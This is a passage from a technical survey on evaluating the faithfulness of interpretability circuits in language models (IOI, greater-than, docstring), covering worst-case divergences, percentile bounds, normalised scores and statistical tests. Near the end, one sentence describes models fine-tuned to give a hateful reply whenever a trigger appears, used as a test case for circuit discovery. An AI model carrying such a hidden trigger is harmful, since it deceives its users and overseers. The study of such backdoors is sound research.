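Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI pairs often involve romantic objects. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts and become active when such an object appears. The dataset contains only eight objects: ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack.

The ten worst crossed pairs give this idea limited support. The clean prompt mentions a kiss in four of them, a necklace in two and a basketball in four. The four pairs with a kiss all share one clean prompt, about Erica and Justin, and five of the ten pairs share the corrupted prompt about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. The names show a clearer pattern than the objects. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a typically female name and the corrupted prompt contains only typically male names. If male and female names were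 equally common and drawn independently, only about one pair in sixteen would fit this pattern.

An appendix to the paper groups all crossed pairs by object and place and compares the extreme values in each group. Pairs with kisses or necklaces do especially badly, but so do some other objects and object-place combinations. There are eight objects, so each has about 125 clean prompts and 125,000 pairs. An object's 99.9th percentile depends on its worst 125 pairs. Each clean prompt appears in 1,000 pairs, so one difficult prompt can determine the result for a whole object.

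The matched pairs support the idea more strongly. Eight of the ten worst involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, compared with about four expected by chance. However, the giver is called Rachel in four of the ten, so the names could also explain the result. Changing only the object would separate these explanations, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did not report such a test.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst crossed pairs share one corrupted prompt, whose parameters include `file`, `filename` and `files`. In all seven, the circuit ranks "file" first, although that name does not occur in the clean prompt. Beyond the top ten, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not confirm a clear explanation for why some docstring prompts did much worse than others.

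### Why greater-than has no comparable failures

The greater-than and IOI circuits had similar average scores in their original tests but differ widely on their worst inputs. Hanna and colleagues found that the greater-than circuit kept 89.5% of the full model's probability difference, close to the 87% for IOI, although the two tests used different measures and ablations. The worst matched divergence is 0.60 for greater-than and 8.83 for IOI.

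The corrupted prompts explain part of this. In the greater-than task, their start year always ends in 01, so the ablated parts of the model favour almost any later year, including the valid ones. In the IOI task, the ablated parts may favour "them" or an unrelated name. The circuit and the full model rank the same year first in all ten of the worst crossed pairs for greater-than.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had a simple explanation for which crossed pairs come out worst. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over the valid years. A clean prompt with a start year ending in 94 leaves five valid years, while a corrupted prompt ending in 01 leaves 98. If the circuit returned the answer to the corrupted prompt, the divergence would be $\ln(98/5)$, or about 3.0. An earlier start year in the clean prompt leaves more valid years, so the divergence is smaller.

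The worst crossed pair has a start year ending in 94, but its reported divergence is 5.31. An uneven spread of probability could explain some of the excess. Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year, so when the start year ends in 01, the model should give 95 much less than an even share. The sizes of the crossed divergences are doubtful here too, since the listed outputs of the circuit and the full model look much more alike than they should for a divergence above 5.

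The matched pairs fail differently. Their worst start years end in 20 or 80, not in the nineties. After 1520, the full model's top choices are 30, 25 and 40, while the circuit's are 21, 23 and 22. All six are valid, but the full model seems to rank round numbers higher here and the circuit does not, which looks like a real but small omission.

The greater-than task is also small enough to test almost completely. Hanna and colleagues use 120 nouns, seven centuries and 97 start years, which allow 81,480 clean prompts, each with one matched corrupted prompt. A million random draws from these ranges would include each prompt about 12 times on average, so 0.60 is probably the worst divergence in the task. The IOI and docstring tasks have far more possible pairs, so a sample may miss the worst one.

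### How many prompts it takes to bound a percentile

A sample may miss the worst input, but it can give an upper bound on a high percentile of the divergence. For example, 99% of all inputs stay below the 99th percentile.

The simplest upper bound on the 99th percentile is the largest divergence in a sample of $n$ independent prompts. It is too low only if all $n$ values fall below the true 99th percentile. Each value does so with probability 0.99, so all $n$ do with probability $0.99^n$. This first drops below 5% at $n = 299$, so the largest divergence among 299 independent prompts is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, because the argument uses only whether each value is above or below the percentile.

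The largest value is often much too high, however. A researcher can get a tighter bound by testing more prompts and using a value slightly further down the ranking. The $r$-th largest value is high enough if at least $r$ of the $n$ values lie above the true percentile. Each value has a 1% chance of lying above it, so the binomial distribution gives

$$\Pr(\text{bound holds}) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{n}{j}\, 0.01^{\,j}\; 0.99^{\,n-j}$$

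For $r = 1$ this is $1 - 0.99^n$, as before. For $r = 6$ it first reaches 95% at $n = 1{,}049$, the figure uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give. They describe the same rule in terms of a safety margin, bounding the 99th percentile with the value 99.5% of the way up the ranking. In a sample of 1,049, that is the 1,044th smallest value, or the sixth largest. They also show that the exact calculation requires far fewer prompts than two standard approximations, the Chernoff bound and Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 1,937 and 59,915.

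Nuclear engineers use the same method, known as Wilks' formula, to decide how many times to run a safety simulation. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured how far the bound overshoots for normally distributed values. The largest of 299 values was about 24% above the true 99th percentile, and the fifth largest of 913 was about 11% above it. Both bounds have 95% confidence, so the extra runs only make the bound tighter.

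Such a bound does not limit how unfaithful the circuit can be on the remaining 1% of inputs. Bounding a higher percentile takes many more prompts. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence requires 31,236 prompts, using a safety margin of 0.05 percentage points.

### A million pairs from two thousand prompts

The formula requires independent values, but the million crossed pairs are not independent. Each pair shares its clean prompt with 999 others and its corrupted prompt with another 999. If the circuit does badly on one clean prompt, the divergence may be higher for up to 1,000 pairs. For instance, the ten worst IOI pairs contain only six different clean prompts.

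To see how much this matters, write the divergence for clean prompt $i$ and corrupted prompt $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the clean prompt, $b_j$ is the effect of the corrupted prompt, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to the pair. With $n$ prompts of each kind, the variance (the squared standard error) of the average divergence is

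$$\frac{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the three effects. Only the last term shrinks with the number of pairs. Suppose that the clean and corrupted prompts each account for 40% of the total variance. With 1,000 of each, the million pairs then determine the average about as precisely as 1,250 independent pairs would. If the two kinds of prompt together account for only 10%, the equivalent number is about 9,900. It never falls below 1,000.

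The same reasoning applies to percentiles, because the share of pairs above a given level is an average of ones and zeros. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the crossed pairs as 1,000 independent samples, while noting that this understates how much information the pairs provide. With 1,000 samples, their bound on the 99th percentile holds with 93.4% confidence. A researcher could satisfy the formula exactly by using each clean prompt and each corrupted prompt only once, which gives 1,000 independent pairs. The million matched pairs are independent draws, so their percentiles are far more precise.

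Crossing can still show whether a failure depends on the clean prompt or the corrupted one. In the docstring task, the seven pairs with "file" have seven different clean prompts, which suggests that the corrupted prompt they share is the cause.

### Searching for circuits without weak spots

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hope to build worst-case scores into circuit discovery. A search that uses these scores may overfit the circuit to a few difficult prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that a circuit can match the full model on a single prompt while computing a very different function elsewhere. Adding edges that bring the circuit closer to the model overall can then worsen the match on that prompt.

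For small image-recognition networks, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used mathematical proof instead of testing circuits on samples of inputs. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, then use a verification program to check whether the two outputs provably stay within a set tolerance of each other, whatever replacement values the ablated parts receive from a continuous range of images. Circuits found with ordinary zero or mean ablation met this standard in only 33% to 63% of cases, depending on the dataset. When they required the proof at every step of discovery, all the resulting circuits met the standard and were about the same size as those found with ordinary ablation.

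The proofs increased the average time per circuit from less than a second to between 3 and 90 minutes, even in these small networks. Verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so worst-case tests of language-model circuits still rely on sampled inputs.

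## Extreme scores on single prompts and near-zero denominators

A single prompt can score very poorly because the circuit fails or because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Wu and colleagues therefore consider extreme scores largely harmless, including the scores of tens of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues found on some IOI prompts.

### Unfaithfulness and the gap behind it

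Wu and colleagues start from how much the output changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. For subject-verb agreement, let $M(x)$ be the total probability of the verbs that fit the clean prompt minus that of the verbs that fit the corrupted one. The full model's effect is

$$Q_G = M_G(x_1) - M_G(x_0)$$

where $x_1$ is the clean prompt and $x_0$ the corrupted one. The circuit's effect, $Q_{G'}$, is the same difference when all edges outside the circuit keep their corrupted values. Unfaithfulness is

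$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{G'}}{Q_G}\,\right|$$

A perfect match scores 0. A circuit without edges has no effect at all, so it scores 1.

On the corrupted prompt, the circuit and the full model give the same output. Unfaithfulness is therefore the gap between their outputs on the clean prompt, divided by the size of the full model's effect:

$$U = \frac{|M_{G'}(x_1) - M_G(x_1)|}{|Q_G|}$$

Two hypothetical prompts show how the division can reverse a comparison:

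| Prompt | Full model's effect | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The gap is twice as large on prompt B, but unfaithfulness is 40 times as high on prompt A.

The score of 20 is still somewhat informative. A circuit without edges would differ from the full model by only 0.01 on prompt A, and this circuit differs by 20 times as much. Any score above 1 means that the circuit has an effect on the output that the full model does not have, even if the effect is small in absolute terms.

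### Weak effects in subject-verb agreement

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging edge scores over many prompts, so the circuit might suit some prompts better than others. To check whether this explains the variation, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Their main example uses GPT-2 small, circuits of about 826 edges and prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]". Most of these prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one, sample 78, reached about 20. Averaging over prompts is therefore not the main source of the variation.

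The score for sample 78 also varies erratically with circuit size, from 0.267 with only 31 edges to around 80 with more. The probability difference lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 2, and a score of 80 is possible only if the full model's effect is about 0.025 or less. Switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt therefore hardly changes the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. With 31 edges, the gap must have been below 0.007.

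Wu and colleagues consider the low score at 31 edges a coincidence. They therefore define pessimistic unfaithfulness, the worst score of any circuit of the given size or larger:

$$\bar{U}(m) = \max_{m \le \hat{m} \le |E|} U(\hat{m})$$

Here $m$ is the number of edges in the circuit and $|E|$ is the number in the full model. In practice, Wu and colleagues take the worst score among the sizes they tested. For sample 78 at 31 edges, this gives about 80 instead of 0.267. The pessimistic score can never get worse as the circuit grows, but one bad size can determine the score of every smaller circuit. When they repeated their analysis with ordinary unfaithfulness, the results were noisier but generally followed the same trends.

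They then compared the prompts using rank correlation, which measures whether one quantity tends to rise or fall as another rises. As the full model's effect grows, pessimistic unfaithfulness tends to fall and the pessimistic version of the gap tends to rise. The fall in unfaithfulness alone would show little, since dividing by a smaller number gives a larger score even if the gap is unrelated to the effect. The rise in the gap is more informative because it means that the prompts with the worst scores tend to have small gaps.

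Together, the two trends imply that the gap grows with the effect, but less than proportionally. For example, if the gap is proportional to the square root of the effect, a prompt with an effect 100 times weaker has a gap 10 times smaller and an unfaithfulness 10 times higher.

Wu and colleagues checked these trends on agreement, IOI and greater-than prompts, using GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and many circuit sizes. The trends mostly held, except in very small circuits, but many of the correlations were not statistically significant. They attribute the lack of significance to templates on which nearly every prompt soon reaches a good score, which leaves little variation to explain.

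Greater-than fits this pattern less well because the gap first rises with the effect and then falls. Wu and colleagues therefore left out the prompts in the top 30% of each template's range of effects before computing the correlation. Despite the later fall, the prompts with the weakest effects do not have the largest gaps.

### Selective contribution scaling

These correlations do not explain why a circuit of the same size should do relatively worse when the effect is weak. Wu and colleagues propose a mechanism called selective contribution scaling. It relies on the edge scores from CEAP, their discovery method, which behave like contributions to the output. Across any complete cut through the model between input and output, the scores add up to the full model's effect.

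A weaker effect therefore goes with lower scores overall, but not every score has to fall by the same factor. According to Wu and colleagues, the scores of the most important edges fall a lot and those of minor edges fall only a little. The poor unfaithfulness then follows in four steps:

1. On a prompt with a weak effect, the main edges contribute much less than usual, while the minor edges contribute almost as much as before.
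2. The minor edges now have a larger share of the total score (ignoring signs), so importance is spread over more edges.
3. A circuit with a fixed number of edges captures a smaller share of the total.
4. The edges left out matter more relative to the effect, and unfaithfulness rises.

Suppose a model has ten main edges and a hundred minor ones. Each main edge contributes 0.08 on a strong prompt and 0.008 on a weak one. Each minor edge contributes 0.002 on both prompts, in either direction. A circuit of the ten main edges captures 0.8 out of 1.0 (80%) on the strong prompt and 0.08 out of 0.28 (29%) on the weak one.

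A smaller share cannot by itself produce a score of 20 or 80. If all contributions had the same sign and were additive, the worst possible circuit would miss the entire effect and have an unfaithfulness of 1. Higher scores require either excluded edges whose effects oppose the circuit's or edges whose effects are not additive.

Suppose that 35 of the minor edges push towards the right answer and 65 push against it, for a net contribution of −0.06. The full model's effect is then 0.74 on the strong prompt and 0.02 on the weak one, while the circuit's is 0.80 and 0.08. The gap is 0.06 on both prompts, but dividing it by the full model's effect gives an unfaithfulness of 0.08 on the strong prompt and 3 on the weak one. The small denominator exaggerates the failure on the weak prompt, but the failure is real. The excluded edges cancel three quarters of the main edges' contribution there, so a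 circuit without them cannot explain why the model is nearly undecided.

The evidence for the mechanism is one correlation for each step and a comparison between sample 78 and another prompt from the same template with a much stronger effect. Wu and colleagues did not vary the effect on a given prompt to test whether the edge scores changed as predicted. They also assume that edges rank in roughly the same order on both prompts. They say this is usually true within a template but less so for greater-than, where the trends had a few exceptions when they averaged the edge scores over each template.

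They advise using unfaithfulness to track how a circuit improves as it grows, but not to compare prompts. For a whole dataset they prefer the ratio of averages, which gives weak prompts less weight. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, also estimate the noise in their faithfulness scores by bootstrapping the test prompts. They count a circuit as failing on another version of a task only if it scores worse than that version's own circuit by more than this noise.

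### Failures that remain without the denominator

The argument applies only to scores that divide by the full model's effect, which KL divergence does not do. Also, the circuit that answered "them" instead of "Tiffany" failed on a prompt where the full model preferred the right name by 5.7 logits, well above its average of 3.56. Wu and colleagues dropped KL divergence because rounding gave some tokens a probability of exactly zero in Pythia-160M, which makes the divergence infinite. They say their KL experiments led to similar conclusions, but they report only logit and probability differences in the main paper.

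Prompts with a weak effect may also be prompts that the model handles differently. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) studied the prompts that the full model gets wrong, where the two candidate answers are often nearly tied. GPT-2 small scores the repeated name higher on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the circuit picked the same name as the model, a test that involves no division.

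Under mean ablation, the manual circuit of Wang and colleagues and circuits from three automatic methods agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. There are only two candidate names, so whenever a circuit disagreed with the model on an error, the circuit gave the right answer.

Near-ties explain part of this difference too, but not all of it. When the model only narrowly prefers an answer, a small disturbance is enough to change it, so Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally narrow margins. On multiple-choice science questions, this removed the difference for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% on errors. For three circuit sizes in Gemma-2-2B, however, agreement on errors was still 15 to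 21 percentage points lower on an easier set of science questions, and a difference also remained in every IOI test.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that the manual circuit was missing heads that help reproduce the model's errors. They added back omitted heads at particular positions, 63 additions in all, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on correct answers. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name reached 20.4%, so the additions did more than make the circuit err more often.

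Some of the missing information is about the object. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had not. When Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would read from "snack", the larger circuit returned to the right name on 107 of them. This supports uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's earlier suspicion that certain objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but it doesn't show which property of the object matters.

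These are real omissions, and they occur on prompts that a researcher might dismiss because the model's preference is weak. But they affect fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so they can account for very little of a 13-point shortfall in the average.

### Scores designed for single prompts

Several recent studies look for a circuit that explains the model's answer to one particular prompt, and so need a score that works on single prompts. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, propose normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF):

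$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min(U,\, 1)$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and any circuit that does no better than an empty one gets 0. This keeps a single extreme value from dominating an average. But the score still depends on the denominator, as three multiple-choice marketing questions from the paper show. Each output is the probability Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gives the correct option minus the average probability it gives the others. The gaps are calculated from the rounded outputs.

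| Question | Full model, clean | Full model, corrupted | Circuit | Gap | Plain ratio | NDF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | 1.09 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the third question, the model gives almost all its probability to an answer that the circuit no longer favors. On the first, the model has hardly any preference and the circuit has a slight one. The score is 0 in both cases, although the gap between model and circuit is almost eight times as large on the third question.

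Wu and Barez use NDF both to choose circuits and to judge them. They generate nine paraphrases of a question, find a circuit for each paraphrase and for the original, and keep the one that scores best on the original. The chosen circuits average about 0.6 on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with only 1.3% of the model's edges. Picking the best of ten on a single prompt could favour coincidental matches like the 31-edge circuit for sample 78. But chance probably doesn't fully explain the scores, since the best of ten random circuits of this size scored only about 0.2 on the astronomy questions.

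A test on gender bias in GPT-2 small also suggests that NDF is useful. Wu and Barez switched off gender-related features they had identified in the circuits, which reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits when they used the best of ten circuits for each prompt and 0.23 when they used the worst. They also found faithful circuits more easily where the model was more confident, even though every prompt in this test had a strong bias to begin with. Weaker preferences may therefore go with less faithful circuits even when the denominator is far from zero.

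Other studies use a different denominator. *MechRL* (2026) defines faithfulness as 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence to the empty circuit's. This denominator also approaches zero if the corrupted prompt produces nearly the same output as the clean one. *The Validation Gap* (2025), on how language models compute arithmetic but fail to check it, calculates the percentage recovered on each prompt and adds edges until the average is between 99% and 101%. In principle, 99 prompts at 90% and one at 1,000% would average 99.1% and end the search.

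*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the ratio and the corrupted prompt. Its method, ACC++, identifies the signals from earlier components that make an attention head attend to a given word. It removes the most important signals one by one until the attention weight drops below a fixed threshold, and the removed signals become part of the circuit. A near-tie between two answers cannot inflate the result of this test. However, the test doesn't show whether the circuit alone would give the model's final answer, because it only measures where the heads attend.

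The measures of the final answer that have no denominator are the raw gap, agreement on the chosen answer and unnormalised KL divergence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* combines KL divergence with accuracy, counting how often the correct token is among the circuit's top one, five or ten predictions.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* that PyTorch's standard formulas for KL divergence lose accuracy when two outputs are almost identical, and sometimes return negative values. The errors affected 19% to 59% of the edge scores in their analysis of circuits in GPT-2 models. With 32-bit numbers, the errors become severe at divergences of around one ten-millionth. The average divergence for matched IOI pairs, 0.59, is millions of times larger, so the problem mainly affects discovery methods that score one edge at a time, because removing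 a single edge may barely change the output.

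## Six circuits put to statistical tests

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without a comparison, so Shi and colleagues turned three common claims about circuits into hypothesis tests and applied them to six circuits. Two are hard-coded in the Tracr models, one that computes the fraction of "x" and one that reverses a sequence. The other four come from trained models: the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, and an induction circuit in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Induction means continuing repeated text, such as adding "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

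A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data might contradict. Researchers calculate a statistic from the data, then calculate the p-value, which is the probability of getting a value at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true. Shi and colleagues reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

The three strict tests check whether the circuit performs the task as well as the full model (equivalence), whether the rest of the model has lost all information about the task (independence), and whether every edge in the circuit matters (minimality).

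| Circuit | Prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | always tied | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Tracr, reversal | always tied | pass | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | 3% | fail | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | 10% | fail | fail (0.01) | pass |
| IOI | 24% | fail | fail (0.01) | fail |
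| Greater-than | 7% | fail | fail (0.000) | fail |

The two circuits that fail every test are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy models and are relatively small.

### Equivalence: counting wins

For each prompt, let $\Delta$ be the circuit's task score minus the full model's. In IOI, the task score is the logit difference. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should beat the other about half the time, so the null hypothesis is

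$$\left|\,\Pr(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon$$

Shi and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1, which allows a true win rate between 40% and 60%. The statistic is the distance between the observed win rate and one half. To be cautious, they calculate the p-value for a true win rate at the edge of the tolerance. With $n$ prompts and an observed distance $t$, it is

$$p = \sum_{k:\,|k/n - 1/2|\,\ge\, t} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.6^{\,k}\; 0.4^{\,n-k}$$

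The test uses every prompt and gives each the same weight, so a prompt with a near-zero denominator cannot dominate the result. But it doesn't account for the size of the gaps. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.001 too low on every prompt fails because it never scores higher than the full model, while a circuit that is 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half passes.

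The test even allows a larger average gap when a circuit's differences vary more. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a win rate of 40% corresponds to an average gap of about a quarter of their standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 logits, a circuit could be 0.5 logits too low on average and stay within the tolerance, compared with only 0.05 logits for a standard deviation of 0.2.

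The verdict also depends on the number of prompts. With six prompts or fewer, no circuit can fail, because even six losses out of six give a p-value of 0.051. A circuit with IOI's win rate of 24% would pass with 25 prompts (p ≈ 0.07) and fail with 50 (p ≈ 0.01). With 6,500 prompts, by contrast, a circuit with a true win rate of 39% would fail about half the time, though it is barely below the acceptable minimum of 40%. If the tolerance were close to zero, almost any systematic difference, however small, would fail the circuit given enough prompts. A "pass" or "fail" therefore means little without the tolerance and the number of prompts.

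Small samples favour the circuit because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit would pass. A stricter test would start from the assumption that the true win rate lies outside the range of 40% to 60%, and pass a circuit only if the data rule this out. With 100 prompts, the original test passes any circuit with 32 to 68 wins, while the stricter test would pass only those with 49 to 51.

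A later paper, *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), counts a circuit as sufficient if the share of prompts on which the circuit loses the behaviour is within two standard errors of zero. For a given loss rate, quadrupling the number of prompts halves this tolerance, so the same rate can pass in a small test and fail in a larger one.

### Independence: what remains without the circuit

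If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, the rest of the model should contain no information about the task. The null hypothesis is therefore that, across prompts, the score of the rest of the model is statistically independent of the full model's score.

Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and test whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's. They use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect both linear and nonlinear relationships. They then shuffle the full model's scores among the prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a stronger relationship than the real pairing. It was about two thirds for induction and only 1% for IOI and docstring.

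A low p-value is evidence that a relationship exists, not that it is strong. The HSIC for greater-than rounds to 0.000, yet the circuit clearly fails the test. Conversely, the induction dataset has only 40 sequences, so the test could easily miss a weak relationship.

The full model's logit difference and that of the remainder, the model without the circuit, can also be related for reasons other than a missing part of the mechanism. If GPT-2 generally assigns "Mary" a higher probability than "John", that bias could raise both scores. The IOI circuit's failure shows that the remainder still contains information related to the model's score, but not that this information helps to identify the indirect object.

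### Minimality: removing one edge at a time

The minimality test measures how much the circuit's score changes when one of its edges is removed:

$$\delta(e, C) = \operatorname{mean}\big|\,s(C) - s(C \text{ without } e)\,\big|$$

Here $s$ is the task score on a prompt, and the mean runs over all prompts.

Shi and colleagues decide whether an edge is necessary by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing edges they assume are useless. To get these edges, they add a random path to the circuit, then remove one of the path's new edges and record the change. They repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and greater-than and 1,000 times for the other circuits. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's own edge has a larger effect than at least 90% of these random edges. Testing hundreds of edges would produce some false alarms, so they divide the 0.05 significance threshold by the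 number of edges tested. A circuit fails if any of its edges is found unnecessary.

The greater-than and IOI circuits fail by different margins. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from least to most important, they could delete about half of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit without much change in faithfulness. In IOI, faithfulness did not fall steadily as they removed more edges, which they attribute to complex mechanisms such as the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name.

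The paper reports conflicting results for the docstring circuit. According to the main text, the circuit passes, although some of its edges can be removed without affecting faithfulness. Random edges in this small model have almost no effect, so an edge needs only a tiny effect to outperform them. But according to an appendix, the circuit fails, and fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones. These results may come from different versions of the experiment. The notes to the published code, blei-lab's *Circuitry*, say that some results changed between the workshop and final versions of the paper, after a rewrite of the code and a new way of counting edges.

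Even a clear pass shows only that no single edge is dispensable. Hadad and colleagues distinguish a circuit in which every component is individually necessary from the smallest possible circuit. Each edge in a circuit can be necessary to that circuit even if a completely different circuit does the same job with fewer edges.

A minimal circuit is not necessarily faithful. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used resample ablation to compare the answers of published circuits with those of the full model on 100 new prompts. The docstring circuit agreed with the model only 34% of the time, while the IOI circuit, which fails all three strict tests, agreed 99% of the time.

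### Hard-coded circuits as a check on the tests

Researchers know the correct circuit in a Tracr model, so a sound test should pass it. The passes in the table are weaker evidence than they seem, because Shi and colleagues could not apply the equivalence test to these circuits. Each circuit gives the same outputs as its model and so never beats it. A literal use of the formula would give a win rate of zero and fail the circuit, so Shi and colleagues count these circuits as equivalent by design.

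The independence test has a similar problem. Its score for these models is the distance between the output and the correct answer. If a compiled model answers every input correctly, this distance is always zero and can't vary with activity in the rest of the model, so any circuit would pass, even a wrong one. The reversal task also has only six inputs, the possible orders of "1 2 3".

That leaves minimality as the most informative check, and its result depends on using zero ablation. Miller and colleagues found that one edge in the fraction model is needed under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, so a minimality test using resample ablation would presumably flag it as unnecessary.

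A good test must also reject bad circuits, and trying it only on correct circuits can't show whether it does. Geng and colleagues checked this for the faithfulness score itself. In ten small, partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, they swapped some of each circuit's components to make altered circuits of the same size. They then looked for cases where the altered circuit scored better on KL divergence but agreed with the model less often on new prompts.

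Under resample ablation, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in at most 9.3% of comparisons with the known circuit in any of the ten models, and the average loss in agreement was at most 0.34 percentage points. Differences this small could be noise, since each test used 100 prompts. Under zero ablation, the rate reached 77%. In one model, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61 points, which is too large to be noise. However, Geng and colleagues always measured agreement under resample ablation, which gives scores based on the same ablation an advantage.

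### Sufficiency: comparing the circuit with random ones

Few circuits can match the full model exactly, so Shi and colleagues also designed two flexible tests that compare a circuit with random circuits. They build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size.

In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 to pass. Larger random circuits make the test harder because they are more likely to contain the important edges. The induction and docstring circuits still beat random circuits that contain 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat ones that contain 90%.

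A random circuit that contains 90% of the model will usually lack something important, so beating one is less impressive than it sounds. Geng and colleagues count 235 edges in the greater-than circuit. If a random circuit included each edge independently with a probability of 90%, it would contain all 235 about once in 56 billion tries. It would contain all 24 edges of the docstring circuit only 8% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because Shi and colleagues add whole paths rather than single edges.

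They use the same idea to define an ideal result. If a circuit is exactly what the model needs, a random circuit should be as faithful only when it contains all of that circuit. By this standard, the induction circuit is closer to ideal than the docstring circuit, though both beat random circuits up to a similar size.

Beating random circuits of the same size is a much easier test. A random set of 235 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would include fewer than two of the greater-than circuit's edges on average, so it would behave almost like an empty circuit. *MechRL* uses this comparison to check that a circuit's particular edges matter, and all 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* beat every random set of their size. Passing shows that the search found something relevant, but a circuit with a large omission could also pass.

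*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls these tests the closest existing example of the statistical practice it recommends, which includes running the same analysis on networks with random weights. It also considers ruling out false findings this way a low bar, because many incompatible circuits can be equally faithful to a trained model.

### Partial necessity: removing random circuits

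The partial-necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. In the easier version, the random circuits are drawn only from the rest of the model, so they share no edges with the circuit under test. All four circuits from trained models pass this version. In the harder version, the random circuits can come from anywhere in the model, and the docstring circuit fails.

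This comparison is most useful when the circuit is large. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* describes models trained to give a hateful reply whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. With standard fine-tuning, the circuits for this behaviour often included more than half of the trained components. In five of six set-ups, removing a random set of components of the same size typically stopped the behaviour too, so stopping it by removing the circuit was only weak evidence that those particular components were responsible.

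Shi and colleagues also found that, under resample ablation but not zero ablation, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. They suggest that every edge in the circuit might be essential to the task, but their minimality results are evidence against this. For IOI, another explanation is that components outside the circuit reduce the model's preference for the right answer, as Miller and colleagues' edge tests suggest. These components stay active when only the circuit is removed, whereas removing everything gives the model's output for the corrupted prompt, which favours neither name.

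Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it. Similarly, when Wu and Barez removed circuits produced by several discovery methods, the rest of the model scored uniformly low, even though the circuits differed in faithfulness.

### What the p-values cover

The p-values for equivalence and independence reflect uncertainty from the limited sample of prompts. Those for minimality, sufficiency and partial necessity reflect uncertainty from the limited sample of random edges or circuits, with the prompts held fixed. Drawing more random circuits makes these p-values more precise but does not show whether the test results would hold on other prompts.

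All five tests also take the circuit as given, so a circuit could pass them even if a search on another sample of prompts would have returned different edges.

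## Rediscovering circuits on resampled data

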